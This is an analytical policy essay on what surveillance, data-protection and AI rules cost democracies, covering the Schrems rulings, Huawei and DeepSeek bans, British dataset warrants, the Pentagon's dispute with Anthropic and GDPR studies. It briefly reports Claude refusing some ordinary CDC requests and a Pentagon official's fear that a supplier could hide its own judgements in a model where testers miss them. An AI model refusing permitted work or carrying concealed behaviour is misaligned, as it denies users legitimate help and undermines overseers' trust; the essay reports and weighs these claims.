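Some of the damage that companies did report came from protectionism. The Cipher Brief notes that China reportedly used the leaks as an additional reason to build and buy its own technology, which suggests that it already had other reasons. In Europe, the wish to displace American companies also predated the leaks. Castro quotes a 2012 European Commission paper on cloud computing whose stated aim was "better competing against the United States in particular". In 2011, the head of Deutsche Telekom's IT services arm called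 for a European certificate that would favour local providers.

Customers who moved their data to Germany did not necessarily gain legal protection either. Castro pointed out that Germany's G10 act let intelligence officials monitor telecommunications without a court order. Buyers reacted to the surveillance they had read about, and Snowden's documents were mostly about the NSA and its British partner.

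### How surveillance became a trade question

The distrust had more effect through European law than through the market. EU companies may send personal data abroad only if it stays protected there. The European Commission can declare a country's protection "adequate", after which data may flow freely. In 2000 it did this for American companies that signed up to Safe Harbor, a set of privacy promises that could not bind the NSA.

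In 2013 Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish data protection authority that Facebook was sending his data from Ireland to the United States, where the National Security Agency could read it. In October 2015 the EU's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbor, the arrangement that allowed such transfers. The court held that a country's data protection is "adequate" only if it is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. A law fails that test if it gives the authorities general access to the content of communications or leaves people without a legal remedy. The USA FREEDOM Act, which Congress had passed four months earlier, reformed surveillance of Americans and did not address Schrems's complaint.

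A replacement called Privacy Shield added an ombudsperson in the State Department to handle Europeans' complaints. The court struck down Privacy Shield too, in July 2020. It found that Section 702 and the presidential order governing the NSA's collection abroad allowed more surveillance than was strictly necessary, and that the ombudsperson could not give the intelligence agencies binding orders. Companies could still use standard contractual clauses, ready-made terms in which the recipient promises EU-level protection, but they first had to check that the destination country's law let the recipient keep that promise.

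In May 2023 Ireland's data protection authority fined Facebook's owner, Meta, €1.2 billion for relying on standard contractual clauses to send data to the United States, and ordered it to stop. Meta appealed. The fault lay in American surveillance law, so Meta could not have fixed it except by keeping the data in Europe.

The court's decision to strike down Privacy Shield had little apparent effect on the wider market. Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 66% of the European cloud market in the quarter of the ruling, according to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers Struggle to Reverse Market Share Losses* (2021), and 69% by the second quarter of 2021 (figures relayed in Alsop, *European cloud providers double in size but lose market share*, 2021).

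President Biden nevertheless changed the rules in October 2022, ordering the intelligence agencies to limit surveillance to listed purposes and to what was necessary and proportionate, for foreigners as well as Americans. Under the order, an official in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence examines complaints. Complainants can then appeal to a new Data Protection Review Court, whose judges come from outside the government and whose rulings bind the agencies, but they never learn whether they were under surveillance. The European Commission approved the EU–US Data Privacy Framework on this basis in July 2023.

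The complaints procedure has been a light burden so far. Only two people had used it by May 2026, according to *The Data Deal Propping Up $9.8 Trillion in US-EU Trade Is Fraying* (Scott, 2026). The limits on collection may restrict the agencies more, but no published figure measures this.

### Whether the framework will last

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework. He argued that the U.S. review court was not independent and that U.S. intelligence agencies could collect data in bulk without prior approval. The General Court dismissed the case on 3 September 2025 (Jones Day, *EU General Court Upholds EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*, 2025). It held that court review after collection was enough, a lighter requirement than the prior approval the European Court of Human Rights had demanded of Britain. Latombe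 appealed to the Court of Justice, and Microsoft has won permission to join the case on the Commission's side (ServerNews, *Microsoft поможет Еврокомиссии отстоять механизм передачи данных из ЕС в США*, 2026).

The General Court judged the framework by the American rules in force in July 2023, and some of the safeguards behind it have weakened since. In January 2025 President Trump removed PCLOB's three Democratic members, which left the board without a quorum. Biden's order had asked the board to check that the agencies' procedures matched the new limits and to review the complaints process every year. The attorney general was also supposed to consult the board when choosing the review court's judges. PCLOB's staff can still investigate, as their 2026 report on Section 702 showed, but the board can't adopt findings. Europeans can still use the complaints process, but they have lost an independent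 check on whether it works.

On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will. The FTC enforces the promises companies make under the framework. *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026), by Schrems's campaign group noyb, counts 259 places where the European Commission's decision on the framework relies on the FTC's independence. The board of EU data protection authorities asked for a review. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reports the response of Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission, who said the ruling mostly concerns the commercial side of the framework rather than government access. Her answer is fair for the FTC but doesn't cover PCLOB, which worked on government access. Schrems is drafting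 a new case.

The expiry of Section 702 in June 2026 has so far changed little for Europeans, because companies must still hand over data until March 2027. If collection then stopped, that would remove one of the main objections the EU's Court of Justice raised in 2020. But the NSA could still intercept foreigners' communications abroad under presidential authority, with no judge involved, and the court objected to that as well. Relying more on that authority would leave Europeans with less judicial oversight than they had under Section 702. If Congress instead renews the law with a warrant rule for searches about Americans, that rule will not meet the court's objections.

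American officials value the relationship at stake at $9.8 trillion. Ordinary trade in goods and services between the two sides is roughly a fifth of that, so the figure must also include business such as the sales of companies' foreign subsidiaries. Alex Greenstein, the US official in charge of the framework, says only that "a lot" of it depends on data transfers, and nobody seems to have estimated how much would stop. Transfers continued after both earlier annulments, mostly under contractual clauses. If each of the more than 3,700 participants spent $100,000 on lawyers to switch to such clauses, the total would be about $370 million, or 0.004% of $9.8 trillion.

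That sum would be too low if the court faulted the surveillance rules themselves. Biden's order also protects data sent under the clauses, so a ruling that its safeguards were inadequate would undermine the clauses too and could put more companies in Meta's position.

### Huawei, DeepSeek and Chinese law

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and companies have no independent court where they can contest a demand. Opponents of the equipment maker Huawei cite this law more than any other. Huawei says it has never received a request to spy through its equipment and would refuse one.

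The law can't explain the first exclusions, since the United States had already shut Huawei out of government contracts before Snowden's leaks. It better explains Australia's decision in August 2018 to bar from 5G mobile networks any supplier likely to be subject to "extrajudicial directions from a foreign government", because that wording makes the missing legal limits the reason for the ban. But Australia is a close American ally, and distrust of a country's legal powers is hard to separate from rivalry with that country when the same governments feel both.

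Britain's decisions on Huawei help separate the effect of Chinese intelligence law from that of American sanctions. In January 2020 ministers allowed Huawei a capped role outside the most sensitive parts of the 5G network. In July they banned operators from buying new Huawei equipment after the end of the year and ordered them to remove existing equipment by 2027. Chinese intelligence law had not changed in those six months, but Washington had cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology, and British security officials said they could no longer vouch for its products. The government expected the ban and earlier restrictions to cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years.

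Huawei's accounts also show that American export controls hurt it far more than foreign 5G bans did. Its revenue fell 29% in 2021. Sales of phones and other consumer goods, which depended on chips restricted by the controls, fell by half. Sales to telephone companies, the business that the bans hit, fell only 7%, and Huawei attributed that partly to China having finished much of its own network. The bans must still have reduced Huawei's growth somewhat. China also retaliated against them. After Sweden banned Huawei, the Swedish company Ericsson's share of a major Chinese 5G order dropped from about 11% to about 2%.

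Governments moved faster against DeepSeek, the Chinese chatbot that became popular in January 2025. Italy's data protection authority blocked it within days. Australia banned it from government devices in February, and the Czech government followed in July, citing Chinese companies' duty to cooperate with the state. In June a Berlin regulator reported the app to Apple and Google as unlawful because DeepSeek had not shown that data sent to China had protection equivalent to the EU's.

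European regulators have applied the test from the Schrems cases to both the United States and China. In May 2025 the Irish authority fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could reach Europeans' data and the company had not shown that Chinese law protected it. TikTok's own assessment had listed China's National Intelligence Law among the problems. Meta's fine was more than twice as large, so rivalry with China can't be the whole explanation.

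DeepSeek published its model for anyone to download, and within days Microsoft and Amazon were offering it from their own servers, where Chinese officials had no access to customers' questions. Users worried about China's National Intelligence Law could therefore use DeepSeek while keeping their questions out of the law's reach, although the model might still give politically slanted answers.

### When buyers act on distrust

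Most buyers can encrypt their files for less than it would cost to leave a foreign provider. Suppose a company thinks there is a 4% chance each year that a foreign agency will read its files, which would cost it €2 million. The expected loss is €80,000 a year. Moving to a local host would cost €200,000 a year in higher prices and disruption, so the company stays. If encryption costs €20,000 a year and cuts the chance to 1%, the company encrypts its files too. These numbers are invented, but Forrester's customers behaved in roughly this way. Encryption keeps files from the provider's government only if the customer holds the keys, and Google says that public buyers now ask about this.

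The cost of distrust can be measured when an authority acts on it, as the Irish regulator did with Meta, or when a government buys for itself and has a comparable alternative. Britain could turn to Ericsson and Nokia for 5G equipment. A European ministry that wants to leave Amazon's cloud has less choice, because American providers invest about €10 billion in Europe every quarter, according to Synergy, and no local company invests nearly as much.

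European governments have begun to pay for alternatives anyway. In April 2026 the Commission awarded four contracts for "sovereign" cloud services worth up to €180 million over six years, according to The News International's *EU gains momentum in push for cloud sovereignty* (2026). That averages at most €30 million a year, or about 0.05% of the European market in 2024. One of the groups includes a joint venture between Google and the French company Thales, according to IT之家's *欧洲加速摆脱美国云服务依赖* (2026). The sellers say customers worry about being cut off. A manager at Deutsche Telekom's IT arm cited the International Criminal Court's loss of access to Microsoft services and limits on the export of some AI models. Stricter wiretapping rules would not ease that worry, because a president could still order American companies to stop supplying their services.

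Weak oversight can cost more than oversight does. Meta's fine alone was more than 25 times the estimated cost of writing every FISA application in 2006, which was under $50 million. The comparison understates the cost of oversight, because the $50 million excludes the many additional applications and the loss of some intelligence that would come with extending such protection to foreigners. But any estimate of what rules cost a democracy should also count the fines and lost sales that come from not having them.

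The United States could repair some of the damage because it could offer safeguards for Europeans' data. The European Commission has approved three successive American data-transfer arrangements and has never found China's data protection adequate. But Biden made the 2022 offer through an executive order, which a president can revoke without Congress's approval.

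## Limits on how governments use AI

Legislators wrote most of the surveillance rules described so far with wiretaps and database searches in mind. Intelligence agencies now train AI models on the kinds of data those rules protect, and armed forces use AI to help choose targets, so legal limits may slow a democratic government's own adoption of AI. Britain's intelligence agencies complained in 2023 that legal limits were slowing their use of AI. The Pentagon spent much of 2026 in court over limits set by a supplier, not by Congress.

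### Public data behind a warrant

The bulk powers that David Anderson reviewed in 2016 include the use of bulk personal datasets, such as passenger lists and telephone directories. Britain's intelligence agencies, MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, need a warrant approved by both a minister and a judicial commissioner to keep and examine these datasets, even if the data is public. Because a news archive contains thousands of names, an agency needs a warrant to train a model on it, but a student, company or police force does not.

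In February 2023 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, argued that these safeguards were "disproportionate for some types of data" and harmed the agencies' development of new tools. It had already asked Anderson to examine the case. *Independent review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (Anderson, 2023) describes some of the tools. GCHQ researchers had used bulk datasets to build a model that searches documents for key words in English and a foreign language at once, so that analysts can sort material they can't read. MI5 wanted models that spot firearms in pictures. Agencies train such models on patterns in the whole collection and don't look up individuals, so the privacy argument for a warrant is weaker than it is for a search.

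Before an agency keeps a dataset, its staff must check it for protected material such as health records, often by hand. They can manage this for a table of names, but nobody can thoroughly check a standard training set for language models, which holds text from billions of web pages. The agency must then apply for a warrant, store the data on a specially secured system and record why it needs to examine the data.

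Between 2018 and 2023, MI5 took a median of more than three months from identifying a dataset to getting a new warrant for it. Suppose a team has to try five datasets before its speech-recognition model becomes accurate. If each needs a new warrant and the team tries them one after another, the approvals would take more than 15 months at that pace. This is a worst case, because the team could apply for all five warrants at once, and MI5 could add a dataset fairly quickly to an existing warrant that covers a whole class of datasets. But a commercial partner can start using the same public data on the day it identifies it.

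Anderson and two colleagues spent long periods inside the three agencies and checked many of their complaints against real operations. Some datasets had lost their value before approval arrived. Officers who shared a room overseas with Ministry of Defence staff couldn't move a dataset from the ministry's terminal to their own, or ask the ministry's staff to search it in a particular way. Data scientists were baffled that they had to wait months for standard open-source training data, and the agencies said this made it harder to recruit and keep them. Anderson found the operational arguments "compelling".

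This is good evidence that the rule did some damage, but it doesn't show how much. The review doesn't count the models that came late or the operations that failed. The Act can't be to blame for the whole three months, since MI5 hoped to halve the time by simplifying its own procedures. The agencies called the double lock itself "reasonably efficient" and, like the Dutch services, complained more about the work before and after it. MI5's old computer systems also caused trouble, although the law made them harder to replace because it requires safeguards that only these agencies need, and manufacturers don't design commercial storage to provide them.

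The burden left Britain worse off than some of its allies. American defence policy gives military intelligence units wide freedom to use public information without outside review, and Anderson found that Canada and Australia also had lighter rules for public datasets. Hostile intelligence services were unlikely to be stricter, so the claim that legal constraints handicap democracies holds on this one point.

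Civil liberties groups disagreed. Privacy International (2023) argued that the technological changes the Home Office cited were already under way and well understood before 2016. Anderson accepted that people had predicted most of them. The objection is fair, but Parliament could have foreseen the growth of data and still misjudged how much work its safeguards would take.

### The lighter British regime

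The agencies asked for a separate category of datasets about which people have a low or no reasonable expectation of privacy, such as news articles, academic papers and company registers. They proposed that a senior manager approve each dataset. Anderson supported the category on condition that a judicial commissioner approve the classification, because an agency will always have an interest in calling its data harmless.

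Parliament adopted the idea in the *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024*. An agency head can now authorise a whole category of such data with a judicial commissioner's approval, and staff can then add datasets to it without returning to the commissioner. The Act also let dataset warrants last for 12 months instead of six. This reduced scrutiny only slightly, since neither ministers nor commissioners had ever refused a renewal. The Act also tightened the law by requiring agencies to get a warrant to examine bulk datasets that remain with a third party, closing a gap the commissioner's office had pointed out in 2019.

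MI5 and MI6 estimated that about 20% of their datasets would qualify for the lighter treatment, and GCHQ about 8%. These shares probably understate the change's value for AI, because the best training data tends to be public.

It is still unclear whether the new rules have sped anything up. The *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), from IPCO, the office that inspects the agencies, covers a year in which the rules could have applied for at most eight months. IPCO's inspectors also check whether the agencies obey the law, not how quickly they build models. A new figure for MI5's median wait would be a better test, and the agencies could publish one without revealing any operation.

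### The Pentagon's 30 days

In *The 30-Day problem*, Enow, a public policy student at Oxford, reports that in January 2026 the Pentagon ordered its staff to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. Enow links the order to fears of a "democracy speed gap", in which China's government can choose a model on Monday and have it running nationwide by Friday, while a democracy works through privacy law and procurement rules. Enow names no Chinese project that moved this fast, and argues that unchecked speed also harms people, such as those trapped in lockdown by faulty Covid-tracking apps.

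On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum requiring every Pentagon contract for AI services to permit "any lawful use". This removes the supplier's own limits on use and leaves only those in law.

The legal limits are looser than many people assume. The main rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive, last revised in January 2023 under President Biden. It does not ban weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, but designers must let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must review some systems before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive that review for urgent military needs, much as FISA allows emergency wiretaps. FISA still applies to surveillance, but agencies can buy large amounts of data about Americans from commercial brokers without a warrant.

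Laws on civilian AI mostly exempt the armed forces. The Atlantic Council's *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* warns that these laws may still affect defence, for instance by changing which products companies offer. The Pentagon buys its frontier models from private companies, so it depends on what those companies are willing to sell.

### Anthropic's two limits

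American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024. Anthropic's contract terms barred them from using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. When the Pentagon asked Anthropic in late 2025 to allow "all lawful uses", the company dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to choose whom to kill, and that AI enables a kind of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it disagreed. On 24 February Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" but gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's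 terms.

The deadline passed, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company and, days later, formally designated it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to address sabotage.

The Pentagon's best argument is about dependence. Once commanders have built a model into their planning, a supplier that keeps a say over lawful uses can leave them unsure whether they can use it when they most need it. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had proposed that the Pentagon phone for permission in real time if it needed an exception. He also feared that Anthropic might build its own moral judgements into a later version of Claude, where testers might not find them. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement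 for a think tank allied with Trump, accepts that Anthropic may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a crucial supplier reserving control over lawful military uses.

Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes.

| Date in 2026 | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Blocks the measures for the time being | |
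| 8 April | | Refuses to suspend the designation |
| 27 August | Rules the measures unlawful | |
| 25 September | | Upholds the designation, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin held that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She accepted that the Pentagon could buy AI from whomever it liked, but found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. The appeals court was deferential from the start. In April its judges weighed one company's financial loss against having courts manage the supply of AI "during an active military conflict" (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In September the majority found "ample support" for designating Anthropic a supply chain risk (Stanciuc 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote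 that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design (quoted in Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

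### What the Pentagon lost

Neither ruling identifies an operation that Anthropic's two limits prevented. The limits had been in force for two years, during which the government raised Anthropic's security clearance and praised Claude. They also existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude, and it could not change or switch off a model the Pentagon had installed.

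The government pointed to two incidents. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. The refusals obstructed government work, but the safeguard that caused them was not one of the two safeguards in dispute. In the other incident, according to Michael, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Anthropic took no action to stop it, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

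A public court record would not show secret losses, and the Pentagon may have wanted the two forbidden uses for the future. Even then, the operational loss would be the gap between Claude and the next best model whose maker accepted the terms. That gap was probably small, because several companies had frontier models of similar ability. Hegseth said he had many other suppliers to choose from, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

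The Pentagon's response was more disruptive than the limits. It gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. The agency that looks after America's nuclear weapons paused projects that used the model, and trade groups said contractors would have to re-engineer products they sold to the government. Yet in April, news outlets reported that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. A defender of the designation could argue that a one-time disruption is better than depending on an unreliable supplier, but that argument is weaker if the Pentagon was wrong to fear that Anthropic was unreliable.

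A legal check might have caught the mistake. Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment by the department's intelligence under secretary. Instead, Michael, who was negotiating against Anthropic, wrote it one business day after Hegseth announced the result. His memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. In court, the government stopped defending that claim and argued only that a future version might be dangerous. Judge Lin found that Anthropic could easily have corrected the error if the Pentagon had raised the concern first. Following the procedure would have delayed the decision by days or weeks, and Anthropic had offered to keep working with the Pentagon in the meantime.

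### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the day after the break with Anthropic, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) describes press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By late November the Pentagon had not released its findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time, but Amodei said in June that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike.

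Whoever turns out to be responsible, the case shows why speed is a poor measure of a targeting system. If a person spent half an hour checking each of a thousand daily targets against recent images, the checks would take 500 hours a day, or about 63 people working eight-hour shifts. Because they could work in parallel, the checks would delay no strike by more than half an hour.

A half-hour delay to check a target matters a great deal for a missile launcher on a lorry and hardly at all for a building. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 targets are buildings and 100 are launchers, that 2% of each are mistakes, and that a check catches half of the mistakes. Checking the buildings prevents nine wrong strikes and loses no targets, because buildings don't move. Checking the launchers prevents one wrong strike but may let 30 launchers escape. These numbers are invented, but a rule that required the check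 only for fixed targets would spare civilians and also improve the system's military performance, because a bomb that hits a school by mistake doesn't destroy its intended target.

A check also needs better information than the original decision had. A reviewer who looked at the same outdated record would have approved the school as a target. If officers did ignore warnings, requiring another approval would have helped only if someone had to act on the objections. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons would not have applied, since according to Amodei a human makes the final decision.

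### Other brakes on adoption

Outdated intelligence is a data-quality problem, and auditors repeatedly find such problems when they ask why governments adopt AI slowly. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined AI for weapons in *Status of Developing and Acquiring Capabilities for Weapon Systems* (2022). It found a slow purchasing process, a shortage of skilled workers, too little usable training data and a lack of trust among the people who would operate the systems, none of which is a rule that protects rights. In *Actions Needed to Improve DOD's Workforce Management* (2023), the same office reported that the Pentagon had not defined who belonged to its AI workforce, so it could not tell how many specialists it lacked.

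The Pentagon wants new models in service within 30 days, but it vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top secret work, and it estimated that removing one company's products would take up to 180 days. MI5's three months was short compared with the 18 months of vetting. Vetting protects the state from spies, so autocracies presumably impose this constraint on their suppliers too.

Britain's National Audit Office (2024) surveyed 87 public bodies for *Use of artificial intelligence in government*. Only 37% had deployed any AI, and 70% described a lack of skills as a barrier. Many respondents also worried about unclear legal liability, which is the closest evidence of over-compliance in the audits. Clearer rules might fix this without weakening protections. However, surveys like this measure managers' beliefs rather than the delay each obstacle caused, and most of these bodies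 do nothing like intelligence work.

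## What data and AI rules have cost companies

Government auditors studying slow AI adoption had to rely largely on managers' opinions. The evidence on companies is better because economists have spent years measuring the effects of one law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR, which took effect on 25 May 2018, requires a company to have a legal ground, such as consent, before it uses anyone's personal data. People can ask a company to show them the data it holds about them or to delete it. Companies must report data breaches within 72 hours, and fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

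The law applies equally to any company that serves customers in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. It therefore puts a German company at a disadvantage to an American one mostly because a larger share of the German company's customers are in Europe.

### Apps and start-ups

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, checked each quarter from 2016 to 2019 which of 4.1 million apps were still in Google's Play Store. The store held 2.8 million apps at the end of 2017 and almost a million fewer a year later. The rate of new launches fell by 47.2%.

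The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations fell nearly as much as the number of launches. If the GDPR was the cause, it removed good and bad apps almost alike, which suggests that developers could not tell beforehand which apps would succeed. If they could, a costly law would have put off only the weak ones, and users would hardly have noticed. The economists estimate that in the long run consumers get about a third less benefit from the app market.

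In a response published by the University of Oxford (2022), Kollnig and Binns attributed much of the fall to Google's removal of apps from its own store. Google had announced in December 2017 that it would remove apps that no longer met its technical standards, the first such removal in the store's ten years. The decline began on 29 March 2018, eight weeks before the GDPR took effect, when 116,654 apps disappeared in one day. Apple had always removed neglected apps from its store, which lost about a tenth of its apps in the following quarters but had been shrinking at a similar rate before.

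The law therefore probably caused the loss of fewer than a third of all apps. Janßen and colleagues' own survey of 650 German developers also suggests a smaller effect. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch a finished one. These shares are substantial but smaller than the store's figures would suggest, though the survey missed developers who had already given up.

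The fall in launches is better supported, because launches also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google's clear-out can't explain. However, launches started falling in both stores before the law took effect. Janßen and colleagues think developers were anticipating it, but the market already had millions of apps and may have been slowing anyway. Both companies sell worldwide, so there is no store unaffected by the law to compare them with.

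Investors also pulled back. In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2021), Jia, Jin and Wagman compared venture investment in Europe with investment in the United States and elsewhere. In the year after the law took effect, monthly deals in European ventures fell by 26.1% relative to American ones, according to *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary by INFORMS, which published the paper. The drop was about 31% for ventures that rely heavily on data and 30.3% for those up to three years old.

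A relative figure like this can overstate what Europe lost. Suppose Europe and the United States each start with 100 deals a month, and investors move ten of them from Europe to the United States. Europe now has 90 and the United States 110, so Europe has lost 10% of its deals but has fallen 18% relative to the United States. The 18% is the right number for judging competition, while the 10% measures the law's effect on Europe itself. Comparing Europe with countries other than the United States gave similar results, so an American boom is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The data stop in April 2019, and the effect had already weakened somewhat after the first six months.

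A later study, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), compared industries that depend on personal data with industries that don't, on both sides of the Atlantic. In the European industries that depend on personal data, funding rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2% relative to the others. American investors also led fewer rounds. A Californian fund may prefer to leave judging a Spanish start-up's legal risk to a local investor, and the start-up then loses the fund's guidance as well as its money.

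### Production costs

Falling numbers of apps and deals don't show how much more expensive it became to run a business. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) used a large cloud provider's monthly records of how much data each customer stored and how much computing it used from 2015 to 2021. The paper compared companies that operate only in the EU with similar companies that operate only in the United States. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the EU companies stored 25.7% less data and used 15.4% less computing than the American ones.

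They then calculated that an average rise of 22.4% in the price of data would have produced that behaviour. Companies need data and computing together and can't easily swap one for the other, so they cut back on both when data becomes more expensive. But data is a small part of most companies' costs, so the effect on total costs was far smaller.

| Industry | Rise in the cost of data | Rise in total production cost |
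|---|---|---|
| Software | 28.1% | 0.62% |
| Services | 20.3% | 0.16% |
| Manufacturing | 15.3% | 0.08% |

Across all the industries studied, this comes to €18.1 billion a year, but even for software companies it is well under 1% of production costs.

The burden would be heavier for some AI companies. If a start-up that reads medical scans spends a fifth of its money on personal data, a 28% rise in the cost of data adds about 5.6% to its total costs, nine times the software average. A company that trains general models spends mostly on computing power, so the share it spends on data would be closer to the table's. Demirer and colleagues left out multinational companies and anything that companies never built because of the law, so their estimate doesn't contradict the studies of apps and investment.

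Other researchers, Lefrere, Warberg and colleagues, found little damage when they compared news websites in the EU and the United States in *Does privacy regulation harm content providers?* The European sites cut tracking and asked for consent more often, and each visitor read fewer pages. But they published as much as the American sites, maintained their quality on several measures, and were no more likely to close. News sites may be less affected than other businesses because they can sell advertising next to an article without knowing much about the reader.

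Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, found that technology companies more exposed to European consumers lost 2.1% of their profits but no sales, and that the loss faded after a year. An earlier version (2022) had put the loss at 8% of profits and 2% of sales across all exposed companies. The estimates depend heavily on method, and Frey and Presidente do not call the link causal. They excluded EU companies to keep other European shocks out of the result, so they measured how much the GDPR cost foreign companies selling into Europe. This is direct evidence that EU companies' foreign rivals bore some of the burden too.

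### Small companies paid more

The studies mostly agree that the law burdened smaller companies more than larger ones. Demirer and colleagues found that the cost of data rose less at larger companies. Frey and Presidente found that smaller companies bore the main burden, and in the 2022 version of their paper, they found large technology companies "relatively unaffected". In a literature review, *Economic research on privacy regulation* (2023), Johnson concludes that the law hurt competition for this reason.

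Compliance takes a larger share of a small company's revenue because much of the work costs nearly the same whatever the company's size. Surveys cited by Demirer and colleagues put the cost of compliance at $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and $70 million for large ones. At those costs, a business with $10 million in revenue would spend 17% of it on compliance, and one with $10 billion would spend 0.7%. Big suppliers also gained in another way. *Privacy & Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2019) found that after the GDPR, websites used fewer outside technology vendors and the market among those vendors became more concentrated.

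So a data law is unlikely to slow the leading companies much. It could still affect the race if it deters investors from funding a start-up that would have become the next leader. Johnson also reports that studies usually, but not always, find harm to companies, that the evidence on innovation is more mixed, and that a good comparison group is hard to find because the GDPR reaches so far beyond Europe. China has since adopted a privacy law too.

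### What AI laws require of frontier developers

AI laws fall into two groups that people often confuse. One group covers frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. The other covers anyone who builds or uses AI for sensitive purposes such as screening job applicants.

| Law | Who must comply | What they must do | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above roughly 10²⁵ training operations | Keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. For the largest models, also test for and reduce systemic risks, secure the model and report serious incidents | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
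| California's SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, protect whistleblowers, report critical incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, with the same revenue threshold | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
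| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Duties similar to California's, plus a yearly independent audit | January 2027, audits from 2028 |

These laws rely on after-the-fact review, so developers don't need an official's permission before releasing a model. The European Commission can later restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

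Jensen Huang's complaint about fifty separate regulations applies only partly here. A company that writes a framework for California can reuse most of it in New York and Illinois, and if it can report an incident within 72 hours, it will also meet California's 15-day deadline. The second and third laws therefore add much less work than the first. But Illinois's audit is an additional requirement, and the total work would grow quickly if states began to demand different tests or safeguards instead of similar documents.

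### A safety budget for a frontier developer

No government has published a careful estimate of what these frontier laws cost a developer, but a rough one is possible. In 2024 The New York Times reported that OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion that year on revenue of $3.7 billion, which implies spending of about $8.7 billion. Based on the GDPR surveys, the documents, reports and audits would cost between $1.7 million and $70 million. The upper figure is probably too high, because it comes from large companies that had to reorganise customer data across every department.

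The EU also requires developers of the largest models to reduce the risks they find, which could cost more than the paperwork. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that filters to stop its models from helping with weapons increased the computing needed to answer users by 23.7%. A year later, it reported that a newer version added about 1%. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $2 billion on computing to answer users in 2024.

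| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, reports and audits | $1.7m | $70m |
| Filters on every question and answer | $20m | $474m |
| Total | $21.7m | $544m |
| Share of $8.7bn spending | 0.25% | 6.3% |

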